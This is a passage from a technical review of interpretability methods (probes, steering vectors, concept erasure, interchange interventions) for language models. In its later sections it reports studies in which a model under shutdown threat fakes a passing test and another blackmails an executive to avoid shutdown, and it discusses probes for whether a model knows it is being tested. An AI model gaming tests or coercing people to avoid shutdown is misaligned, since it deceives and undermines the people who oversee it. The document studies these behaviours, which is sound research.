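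In work for Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on more practical tasks. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and what their output vectors contribute to the text. The output vectors required no labelled examples or training, and steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so the choice of layer matters less.

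If these results hold for more concepts, researchers can use neurons as a check on directions extracted from contrast pairs. A neuron's output vector comes from the model's weights, so a researcher's choice of examples cannot distort the vector, although it can still bias which neuron the researcher picks.

### How the methods compare

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared most of these estimators on the same concepts in *AXBENCH*. They took 500 concepts from the feature descriptions of existing SAEs for two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and tested two layers of each model. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive replies, and the model under test wrote the negative ones.

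The detection test included hard negatives, texts that use a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, each method had to bring the concept into answers to ten ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, used half of the instructions to choose the best one for each concept, and reported results on the other half.

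| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Low-rank representation finetuning (LoReFT) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (2B model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
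| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA on positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained to make positive replies likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |

To test prompting, Wu and colleagues had another model write an instruction to include the concept, then placed it before the user's request. Prompting steered the model better than every method that works on activations, and its lead was larger on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07. The three finetuning methods came next. Full finetuning and LoRA change the model's weights, while LoReFT learns a change to the activations instead.

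Of the methods that steer with a single vector, only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came close. It trains one vector for both reading and steering. During training, the steering strength is the average of the highest readings along the vector in each text, so the vector has to detect the concept in order to produce it. A penalty keeps the other readings low.

As in the two-dimensional example, the probe steered much less well than the mean difference (0.098 compared with 0.239). But the probe's theoretical advantage at detection did not appear with this amount of data, and the two methods were statistically tied. Detection and steering also differed in the two SAE rows, where choosing features with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

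Two of the low scores are weaker evidence about the methods than they seem. Wu and colleagues ran LAT on randomly paired activations, although Zou and colleagues had found that it works best on pairs that differ only in the concept. The concepts also tend to be associated with particular words, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier that only counts words reached a detection score of 0.914, higher than SAE features chosen by description. AxBench is therefore weak evidence about a concept like trust in the user, which a model can show without using any characteristic word.

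### What later work changed

Most of the dispute since then has been over SAEs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributed part of their poor performance to how Wu and colleagues chose the features. Some features reflect the model's input and others affect its output, but few do both. Keeping only features with a strong effect on the output nearly tripled SAE steering scores on Gemma-2-9B. SAEs became the best single-vector method at the later of the two layers and reached 90.7% of the best single-vector score at the earlier one. Even triple the original scores of 0.191 and 0.140 would be less than 0.6, well short of prompting.

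*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The texts that activate a feature can suggest a meaning that holds only in one dataset, so the paper evaluates a feature's description by steering with the feature, at a strength chosen for that feature. On a narrower task, *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered models towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals. Its method, which uses gradients to optimise sparse features, scored highest on five of the six levels. It scored 0.950 for "understand", compared with 0.752 for a mean-difference vector, but led the next-best method by only 0.01 for "evaluate".

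*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) replicated the AxBench result for prompting. Its own steering prompts for Gemma-2-9B averaged 93 tokens and scored 1.079, almost the same as the 1.075 in AxBench. A prompt is the better starting point when the only goal is to make a model mention a concept. Directions are useful because they can show how the model represents the concept and change that representation while the text stays the same, which a prompt cannot do.

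### Building 1,036 vectors from stories

The mean difference requires good contrast pairs for every concept, and writing them by hand had limited researchers to a few concepts at a time. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used language models to write the contrast pairs for 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety. A person supplied only a sentence or two on how the opposites in each pair differ. For genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking, for example, the description contrasts an agent that works towards the real objective with one that finds a way to get credit without achieving it.

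A generating model first wrote a shared setting, then two stories from it, one for each pole. Two models wrote the full set, which spans five languages and ten genres. It contains 1,000 stories per pole, or about 2 million in all, and cost roughly $500. Scherbakov and colleagues ran the stories through six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters each and averaged the activations over each story, skipping the first 50 tokens. They then subtracted the mean for one pole from the mean for the other.

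A direction can be defined by a pair of opposites rather than by a single concept. For example, a vector that contrasts calm with the average of many other emotions mostly captures the difference between positive and negative feeling, because most of the others are negative. Contrasting calm with anxious gives a more specific direction. Trust also requires a choice of opposite, which could be suspicion, neutrality or a request for proof.

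Scherbakov and colleagues had enough stories to measure how much data a direction needs. A vector needs far fewer stories to detect a concept well than to have a stable direction. With only 8 stories per pole, the vectors separated new stories with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model, but two vectors for the same concept from different sets of 8 stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. The similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93 with 128 stories per pole, and exceeded 0.99 with 500. Comparisons of angles between vectors from a few dozen examples are therefore doubtful, because two such vectors may differ through sampling alone.

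Vectors needed more data to stabilize when the stories for a concept's two poles used similar words. Truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5% to stabilize in every model tested. Trust in the user may well be slow too, because a model's replies can use almost the same words with or without that trust.

The vectors also worked when Scherbakov and colleagues tested them on stories from a language, genre or generating model that they had left out of the extraction data. The median AUROC was at least 0.993 in each case. But vectors computed from one generating model's stories had a median cosine similarity of only about 0.87 with vectors computed from the other model's, so part of each vector reflects which model wrote the stories.

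In a harder test on real text, Scherbakov and colleagues ranked samples of 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 web passages by their readings for each pole of every pair, then had another model, gpt-oss-120b, check the top 128. About half of those texts contained a passage that clearly expressed the intended pole. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in each model, and about nine in ten had 64 or more. However, finding clear cases at the top of a long list is easier than deciding whether a given reply shows a concept, and the test did not measure how many cases the vectors missed. Scherbakov and colleagues also caution that a high reading can come from a nearby or correlated direction.

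Scherbakov and colleagues tested steering with neutral prompts drafted by gpt-oss-120b. They kept 24 usable prompts for each of 1,035 pairs and steered the model towards each pole in turn. The ratings followed AxBench, including its 0-to-2 scale. At the best layer and strength for each model, the average score was 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.18 for Gemma-2-9B. Difference in means scored far lower in AxBench, at 0.239, but AxBench asked models to work a concept into unrelated answers, whereas these prompts matched each pair's theme and invited answers that could show either pole. Unsteered answers could also earn points.

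When a user asked Qwen3-8B to argue that it was better than rival systems, steering it towards overclaiming made it call itself "the ultimate genius", while steering it the opposite way made it offer to explain its capabilities and limitations. Strong steering also made some answers highly repetitive. When Scherbakov and colleagues steered towards the second pole of each pair at the highest strength, this happened in 47% of Qwen's answers and 1.9% of Gemma's.

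In one of their published examples, a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for help understanding a new office policy. Without steering, the reply was an offer to help and a request for the text. With steering towards terseness, the reply was "I can't help with that." The vector shortened the reply, but also changed it from compliance to refusal.

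## Why does a direction that predicts a concept not show that the model uses it?

A direction can detect a concept in almost every new example and still have no effect on what the model writes. This can happen for three reasons. The probe itself may have learned to compute the labels from other information in the activations. The model may encode the concept in one layer without any later layer using it. Or the direction may represent something else that differed between the examples, such as length, tone, topic or refusal.

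### The probe learned the task itself

Activations encode which word the model is processing, so a flexible enough probe can use that word to look up almost any label, even one the model never computes.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced the classic test of whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model has learned or what the probe has memorised. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

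| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes have similar accuracy on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising. Which layer looks better also depends on whether we compare accuracy or selectivity. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than one on the first layer, but higher selectivity (31.4).

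*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives each word one fixed random tag, so the best strategy is to memorise the tags. High accuracy on the control task therefore shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it memorised on the real task.

Most researchers now use linear probes, but the problem persists with large models. In a space of n dimensions, a linear classifier can separate n + 1 points in general position however they are labelled. So with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, a probe can fit random labels perfectly. Testing on new examples reveals this only if they share nothing with the training examples that the probe could have memorised. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) probes whether models encode which of two things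 causes the other. It puts each question and its reversed version in the same set, either training or test, and also trains probes on shuffled labels.

### No later layer reads the information

A selective probe shows that the information is in the activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words, uses such information by removing it and measuring how much worse the model performed. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict a property, projected the activations so that this classifier could no longer predict it, and trained a new classifier on what remained. They repeated this until a new classifier did about as badly as always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer, which had predicted about 94% of words correctly before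 the removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could tell where phrases began, yet removing that information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only about 0.09. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. But when they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about the starts and ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, slightly more than removing random directions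 did.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the experiment and found that the removal method was too crude. With a finer set of part-of-speech tags, the original method removed so many directions that removing the same number at random did more damage. The paper also tested two methods that are more precise, removing about one direction per class. For the 12 parts of speech, word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 86.9% with one method and 90.2% with the other, while random removal lowered it by at most 0.2 points. BERT does use parts of speech, but less than the original figures suggest. Removing too much should make harm more likely, so this flaw does not explain why removing phrase boundaries was harmless.

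Larger models also carry information they no longer need. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that also takes images. Linear probes identified the object in a picture from the activations at the image's positions throughout the model. Setting those activations to zero in an early layer ruined the model's descriptions, but doing so after layer 12 hardly affected their coherence. By then, the model had moved the image information to the text positions.

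A model can also use only part of a direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth direction in Gemma-2-9B that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the whole direction changed the model's true-or-false answer for 18.1% of statements, so the direction had a causal effect. They then split it into sparse-autoencoder features. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the direction changed 6.8% of answers. The figure rose to 12.1% when they removed 16 closely aligned features that were also among those to which the answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 random features changed 0.7%. Much of the information in the direction therefore had little to do with the model's answer.

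*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) found that steering had almost no effect in another model, Gemma 3 4B. The model read stories about gains and losses that were either settled or still only on paper, a difference that affects how much risk people take. A mean-difference direction computed from 756 matched pairs separated the two cases on new prompts, but steering with it at five strengths left the model's median bet and median appetite for risk unchanged. Each standard deviation increase in the reading along this direction predicted a bet 84 Swiss francs larger, but only 5 francs larger after controlling for features of the prompts. However, steering with this direction may simply be a weak way to change the model's representation of the concept, since it also had little effect on whether the model labelled an outcome as settled. The model did so for 14.0% of prompts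 without steering and 19.8% with it.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of turning a readable signal of whether an answer would be correct into a steering direction. None consistently improved the answers, though the tests were small. Some other directions do affect the model's replies when tested. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a fitted direction reduced the number of derailed replies from 21 to 9 out of 50, while removing a random one reduced it only to 19.

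### The contrast set varied something else

Even if the model uses a direction, the direction may represent something other than the concept it is named after. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which also differ in format. One such probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests, but also 94.5% of ordinary requests that Devbunova had rewritten in a benchmark format. Length could not explain this, because she had matched it, and rewriting the requests in an academic tone had almost no effect. When she trained the probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests.

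Topic can have the same effect. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) built vectors from examples of which about 90% came from one group of topics. One kind of mean-based vector then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the topic component from the mean difference gave a score of 0.583. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), the examples of formal writing came from news and government proceedings. Steering a model towards formality made it repeat "president of the Senate" instead of writing formal reviews.

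The model's own answers can be a confound too. Suppose a researcher looks for a direction for good reasoning by subtracting activations for wrong answers from activations for right ones. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out that if most of the mistakes have the same correct label, the direction will mainly capture that label.

Even published contrast pairs can differ in more than the intended concept. One formality pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a professional email about quarterly results with a text message to a friend, so the audience and medium change along with the formality. A contrast set for trust has the same problem, as these three versions of one pair show.

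| Version | Trusting example | Distrusting example | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | A user says a story is their own and asks for a shorter version. The model shortens it. | A user says they are a company's accountant and asks for its payroll. The model briefly refuses. | Request, topic, length, tone, refusal |
| Same request | The model shortens the story. | The model declines to shorten the same story because it cannot tell who wrote it. | Length, tone, refusal |
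| Same request and same help | "As this is your story, I have kept your ending", then the shortened story. | "I can't confirm this is your story, but I have kept its ending", then the same shortened story. | The wording of one sentence |

Because both replies answer the same request, its topic doesn't contribute to the difference between their activations. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) recommends such matched alternatives for the same reason. Both replies also give the same help, which rules out compliance as the source of the difference. The researcher can also record activations only over the shortened story, where the replies have identical words and any difference must come from the opening sentence. That difference could still reflect polite hedging rather than distrust, so the set needs several ways of expressing each.

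In *Does your LLM trust you?*, vectors meant to represent trust reduced refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct more than a vector for compliance did. That could mean trust affects compliance inside the model, or that the trust vectors also represented compliance from the start.

The set should also include replies that refuse, some that accept the user's claim and some that doubt it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can fail when two concepts always agree in its training examples. A version of Gemma-2-9B played a game in which it had to tell an ally the value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true answer and the answer the game called for were always the same. A truth probe trained only on those rounds had an AUROC of 0.006 with rivals, which could look as if the model had hidden the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of round scored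 1.000, although it also had about twice as many examples. The truth was still readable, but training only on rounds with allies could not distinguish it from the answer the game called for.

Some correlations come from language itself. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary language in which "walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The choice of verb then reveals its grammatical number, so a probe can still predict number after a researcher has erased the true number direction. Better contrast pairs help only if the researcher can find or construct examples that break the correlation.

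### A direction that predicts cheating but does not control it

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 study by an independent researcher, found that a direction's ability to predict a concept did not match its ability to control the model's behavior. The researcher submitted it to the forum LessWrong, whose automated filter rejected it under a rule against LLM-written work, so its results need more caution than most. The study used the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which had not been trained to cheat. The prompt made the model a coding assistant on its last attempt at an impossible test, threatened shutdown if it failed, and gave it a way to fake a pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each response cheated.

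The first experiments steered the model with emotion vectors built from pairs of stories. In the main scenario, the model cheated in 26% of responses without steering, 44% when steered towards calm and confidence, and 4% when steered the opposite way. In another scenario, where the model could copy a stored answer, steering in either direction reduced cheating from 46% to 24% or less.

The author then trained a probe on activations from the responses. Within a single condition, it separated cheating from honest responses well, but subtracting its direction at every token did not reliably reduce cheating. In three conditions, the cheating rate changed by −10, +3 and +7 percentage points with Sonnet as the judge, and by 0, −30 and +2 with Claude Opus 4.7. With 30 to 50 responses per condition, the experiment could rule out a large, consistent effect but could have missed a 20-point effect in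 a single condition. The judges' labels also differed widely, giving cheating rates of 80% with Sonnet and 33% with Opus for the same unsteered responses.

The probe may have detected cheating that was already under way, since readings along its direction peaked about halfway through the cheating responses. Probes trained on activations from before the response predicted cheating with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 on conditions included in training, but only 0.49 to 0.52, no better than chance, on conditions left out. They had learned to recognise each condition and its usual rate of cheating, much as ELMo's probes could memorise words and their tags.

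A separate "authorization" direction had much larger effects. The author built it from 100 pairs of stories in which an AI agent acts with or without authorization, then removed its component along the calm direction. The author tested it in nine conditions, with 100 responses at each steering strength, judged only by Sonnet. In seven conditions, cheating was 14 to 52 percentage points higher with the direction added than with it subtracted, and subtracting it reduced cheating by 5 to 45 points compared with no steering. In the condition with the largest effect, the cheating rate was 65% without steering, 20% with the direction subtracted and 72% with it added. Steering made no difference in the condition where cheating meant inserting a row into a database.

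The result also depended on the stories. A new set of 100 pairs produced another vector that worked, but a set of 50 pairs matched for emotional tone did not. The smaller set may have been too noisy, or emotional tone may have caused part of the original effect. Cosine similarity to the original vector did not predict which new vector would work, since it was slightly higher for the one that failed (0.67) than for the one that worked (0.60). Although the original vector was orthogonal to the calm direction, steering with it moved the responses about half as far along that direction as along the authorization direction.

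The author concludes that adding a direction can control cheating, while suppressing a probe's direction cannot. But the two experiments used different directions, layers and operations, and subtracting the authorization vector did reduce cheating. The results may depend more on what each direction represents than on whether it is added or suppressed. The probe's direction may mark cheating as the model writes it, while the authorization direction may affect whether the model treats the shortcut as permitted. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, another forum study, found a similar difference in Gemma 3 12B. A probe could detect that the model was about to blackmail an executive to avoid shutdown, but only late. Steering along the probe's direction had little effect, while steering along a direction for the model's emotional state could make blackmail more or less frequent.

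## Which experiments show that a direction is causal?

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for a behavior, and removing it tests whether it is necessary, so the two experiments can correctly give opposite answers. Suppose a model relies on a user's claim when either a trust direction or an eagerness-to-please direction is active. Adding trust is then enough to make the model rely on the claim, but removing trust changes nothing if the eagerness direction is also active. Now suppose the model relies on a claim only when the trust direction is active and the user has made a clear claim. Removing trust then stops the model from relying on the claim, but adding trust has no effect if the user has claimed nothing.

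Neither experiment shows whether the model uses the direction on ordinary inputs. To find out, researchers take the values the model computes on one input and put them into its run on another.

### Adding the direction

Activation addition tests sufficiency. If adding αv makes a model accept claims that it would otherwise question, a change along v is enough to cause acceptance at that layer and on those prompts. This doesn't show that the model normally accepts claims this way. The vector may also carry a second concept, as the "trust" vector in the earlier example carried compliance, and either concept could have caused the change.

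A null result from steering is weak evidence because the layer, the steering strength or the vector itself may be wrong. Researchers can narrow down the cause by first checking whether steering changed the concept itself, which it hardly did in Walsh and Barkett's experiment.

### Removing the direction

Directional ablation tests whether a direction v is necessary for a behaviour by removing the component of the activations along v. If the behaviour stops, it depended on that component or on something else that the projection removed. But ablating one direction may leave the concept readable from other, correlated directions. Concept erasure methods are designed to prevent this by changing the activations so that no linear classifier can recover the concept, while otherwise altering them as little as possible.

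The repeated projection used in amnesic probing is one such method, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, which introduced the method known as RLACE, replaces the repetition with a contest between a classifier θ and a projection P that may remove only k dimensions. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes the contest as

min over θ, max over P of the sum of loss(label, θ·Ph)

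Training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to predict the concept from the projected activations, and adjusts the projection P to make those predictions as bad as possible. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) found that removing a single dimension was enough to hide linearly encoded gender. It also warned that the method protects only against linear classifiers.

*LEACE* (2023) does without the contest, because the best solution has a formula. A linear classifier has nothing to work with if the activations have zero covariance with the concept's label, which for a yes-or-no concept means that both groups have the same mean. LEACE is the smallest edit of its kind that achieves this, measured by the average squared change to the activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the formula as follows, with h for the activation:

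h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation and Σ is the covariance matrix. Reading from right to left, the formula centres the activation and rescales it so that every direction has the same variance and none are correlated. P then picks out the part that varies with the label, and Σ^(1/2) converts that part back to the original scale so that it can be subtracted. For a yes-or-no concept, this simplifies to

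h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / w·Δμ] Δμ, where w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

So LEACE measures the concept with the probe's vector, w, and subtracts it along the mean difference, Δμ. In the earlier example, the concept raised only the first entry, but text length affected both, with a covariance of 0.8. Suppose an activation is 2 above average on the first entry and 1 above average on the second. LEACE subtracts 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 from the first entry, leaving it 0.8 above average, the amount predicted from text length alone. Setting the first entry to its average would also hide the concept, but it would delete that entry's information about length too. If the two groups are equally large, the average squared change is 0.61 with LEACE and 1.25 with the entry set to its average.

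Removing one direction is always enough in theory to erase a yes-or-no concept, so a successful erasure by either method doesn't show that the model stores the concept in one dimension. If a new probe trained after the erasure scores at chance, that shows only that the erasure worked. To find out whether the model's output depended on the information, researchers have to check how the output changes after the edit, as in amnesic probing.

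Researchers who erase a concept also need to know what else they erased. Guerner and colleagues set out four criteria. What remains after erasure should contain nothing about the concept (erasure) and everything else (stability), while the removed subspace should contain everything about the concept (encapsulation) and nothing else (containment). To keep correlated features from distorting the measurements, they combined the concept part of one activation with the remainder of another. A one-dimensional subspace found with LEACE held much of the information about whether a verb is singular or plural, and removing it left other information relatively intact. Changing the value in a one-dimensional subspace also controlled whether two language models used a singular or plural verb, but the same approach failed for grammatical gender in French.

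### Swapping values between inputs

An interchange intervention uses two inputs. The researcher runs the model on a source input, records how far its activation extends along v, and gives the activation on a base input the same reading:

h′ = h(base) + (v·h(source) − v·h(base)) v

With v = (0.6, 0.8), a base activation of (2, 1) has a reading of 2 and a source activation of (1, −2) has a reading of −1. The swap gives (2, 1) − 3v = (0.2, −1.4), the same result as steering with α = −3. In a swap, though, the model's own activations determine the strength, so the experiment tests whether differences of the size that actually occur along v can change the output.

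The researcher also has to predict the new output before making the swap. To test a trust direction, the source could be a prompt from a user whose claim the model accepts, and the base could be the same request from a user whose claim it questions. If the direction carries trust, the model should accept the second user's claim after the swap. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the prediction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop the theory behind such tests in *Causal Abstraction*.

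Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for a direction when the researcher doesn't already have one. It starts with an arbitrary direction or subspace and adjusts it by gradient descent until swaps along it produce the predicted outputs. In a standard test, GPT-2 is told that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and has to answer "Mary". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used DAS to look for a direction that represents which of the two names came first. A single trained direction in the residual stream reached an interchange accuracy of 70%.

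Swapping can also show how much of an effect a direction doesn't explain. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, a model that can sometimes tell when researchers have added a concept's steering vector to its activations. The paper computed a direction as the mean difference between the vectors the model usually detected and those it usually missed. Replacing the detected vectors' components along this direction with those of missed vectors lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping the original components and swapping everything else lowered it to 44.4%. Both the direction and the remainder therefore affected detection, and adding the direction alone would not have shown the remainder's effect.

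### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

DAS is trained to find directions with large effects, so a larger effect is not reliably stronger evidence that a direction is causal, although researchers often treat it that way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared DAS with whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation from the source and involves no training. Swapping along a trained direction often changed the output more than copying the whole activation, even though the direction is only part of it.

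Suppose the source activation differs from the base by Δ = (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 for every unit of either entry, so its gradient is w = (1, 1). Copying the whole activation raises the output by 1. A swap along a unit vector d raises it by (d·Δ)(w·d). For d = (0.92, 0.38), which lies halfway between Δ and w, this is 0.92 × 1.31 ≈ 1.21. The swap raises the first entry by only 0.85, but it also raises the second by 0.35, even though the source and base have the same second entry.

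Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, DAS with its usual training objective had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the whole input, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, it missed by a median of only 3.0%. Inside six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Mean differences, which are not trained on the output, had 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching when summed over most of these sites.

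The excess therefore comes largely from the training objective. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state next to the effect of any trained direction. If patching the whole state at a site has no effect but patching a trained direction there does, the direction's effect is not evidence that the model uses that site.

### The controls a sound test needs

All of these experiments disturb the model, and any disturbance can change its answers. At least six controls help separate the effect of the concept from the effect of the disturbance.

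- Random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. If they change the behaviour as much as the steering vector does, the size of the push explains the effect.
- A vector orthogonal to the target. It is most informative when it represents something that varied along with the concept, such as the length of the replies, after the researcher has removed its component along the target. A random vector with that component removed adds little, because in thousands of dimensions it was almost orthogonal already.
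- Several strengths, both positive and negative. Adding the concept and subtracting it should have opposite effects. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the model noticed both a vector and its exact opposite for 23.3% of the pairs of detectable concepts tested, so a test with only one sign could have mistaken a reaction to any change along that line for a reaction to one concept.
- Inputs that played no part in finding the vector or choosing its layer and strength. A vector trained on one pair of facts may do no more than turn one particular answer into another.
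- Checks of fluency and general ability. A model that writes gibberish stops lying, complying and refusing all at once, so a drop in any of these means little by itself.
- Open-ended answers as well as multiple choice. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but a vector can change them by making one letter more likely. Open-ended answers are closer to ordinary use, but the result then depends on who or what judges them.

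The choice of measure matters even when the answers are easy to score. Wu and colleagues describe a model whose probability for the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 after an intervention. By a common measure based on log-odds, the intervention has removed about half of the model's preference for that name, but the model still gives the same answer.

### Three tests of one concept

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied steering, erasure and DAS to the same concept, whether an answer is correct. They tested 11 models from five families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The models read correct and incorrect answers to the 817 TruthfulQA questions instead of writing their own. A linear probe on the last token separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97. A probe given only the answer's length scored 0.54, and a probe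 trained on the original answers scored 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions.

For the main steering test, Cho and colleagues trained a probe on 200 questions and added its vector at every token while Qwen2-7B answered the other 617. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at the strongest negative setting and 52% at the strongest positive one. They then repeated the test on five other instruction-tuned models, using a direction chosen for its covariance with correctness. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate fell between the strongest negative and strongest positive settings.

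| Model | Correctness direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The average effect is 6.8 points for the correctness direction and about −0.5 for each control, so the direction matters. The evidence for individual models is less clear. With 617 questions, the difference between two error rates of this size has a standard error of about 2.8 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. Gemma's 2.8-point effect could therefore be chance, and the orthogonal control had a larger effect of the opposite sign. The orthogonal control was a random vector with its component along the target removed, so it was nearly the same test as the random control.

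Steering along the direction shifted the error rate somewhat, but even steering at full strength left Qwen2-7B with more than half of the questions wrong. A different vector might have a larger effect, since probe vectors steered much less well than mean differences in AxBench.

The scoring is a larger problem. Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones. Steering could change the wording of an answer, and so its score, without making it more accurate. When they compared this method with scoring by a language model on 300 answers, the two methods often gave different results. They did not report how fluent the steered answers were.

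For the erasure test, they applied RLACE to activations from five models and then tried to detect correctness again. The AUROC fell from 0.77–0.94 to 0.48–0.51, which is chance. After 32 rounds of INLP, however, the AUROC was still 0.58–0.60 in the two GPT-2 models and 0.72–0.75 in the three larger ones. This may be because the INLP classifiers partly fitted noise (the first one separated GPT-2's training examples perfectly), so some of the directions INLP removed had little to do with correctness.

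Cho and colleagues used DAS to train subspaces of 1 to 32 dimensions in the same five models. The best size was between one and five dimensions in every model, and they conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. But a single dimension scored within about 0.01 of the best size in all five models, so the results are also compatible with one dimension carrying the effect.

Cho and colleagues say that steering tests whether the direction has an effect, erasure tests whether it is necessary, and only DAS limits the number of dimensions. But they ran erasure and DAS on saved activations and scored the results with a classifier, so neither test changed what a language model wrote. RLACE, the erasure method, showed that the classifier needed the direction, and DAS showed that swapping a few dimensions could flip the classifier's prediction.

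In all three tests, a few directions contain most of the linear information about correctness. Only steering shows an effect on the models' answers, and that effect is modest. To test whether the model needs the direction, researchers would have to erase it while the model writes and see whether the model makes more mistakes. To test whether the model uses its own variation along the direction, they would have to swap the direction's values between two questions and let the model finish its answers.

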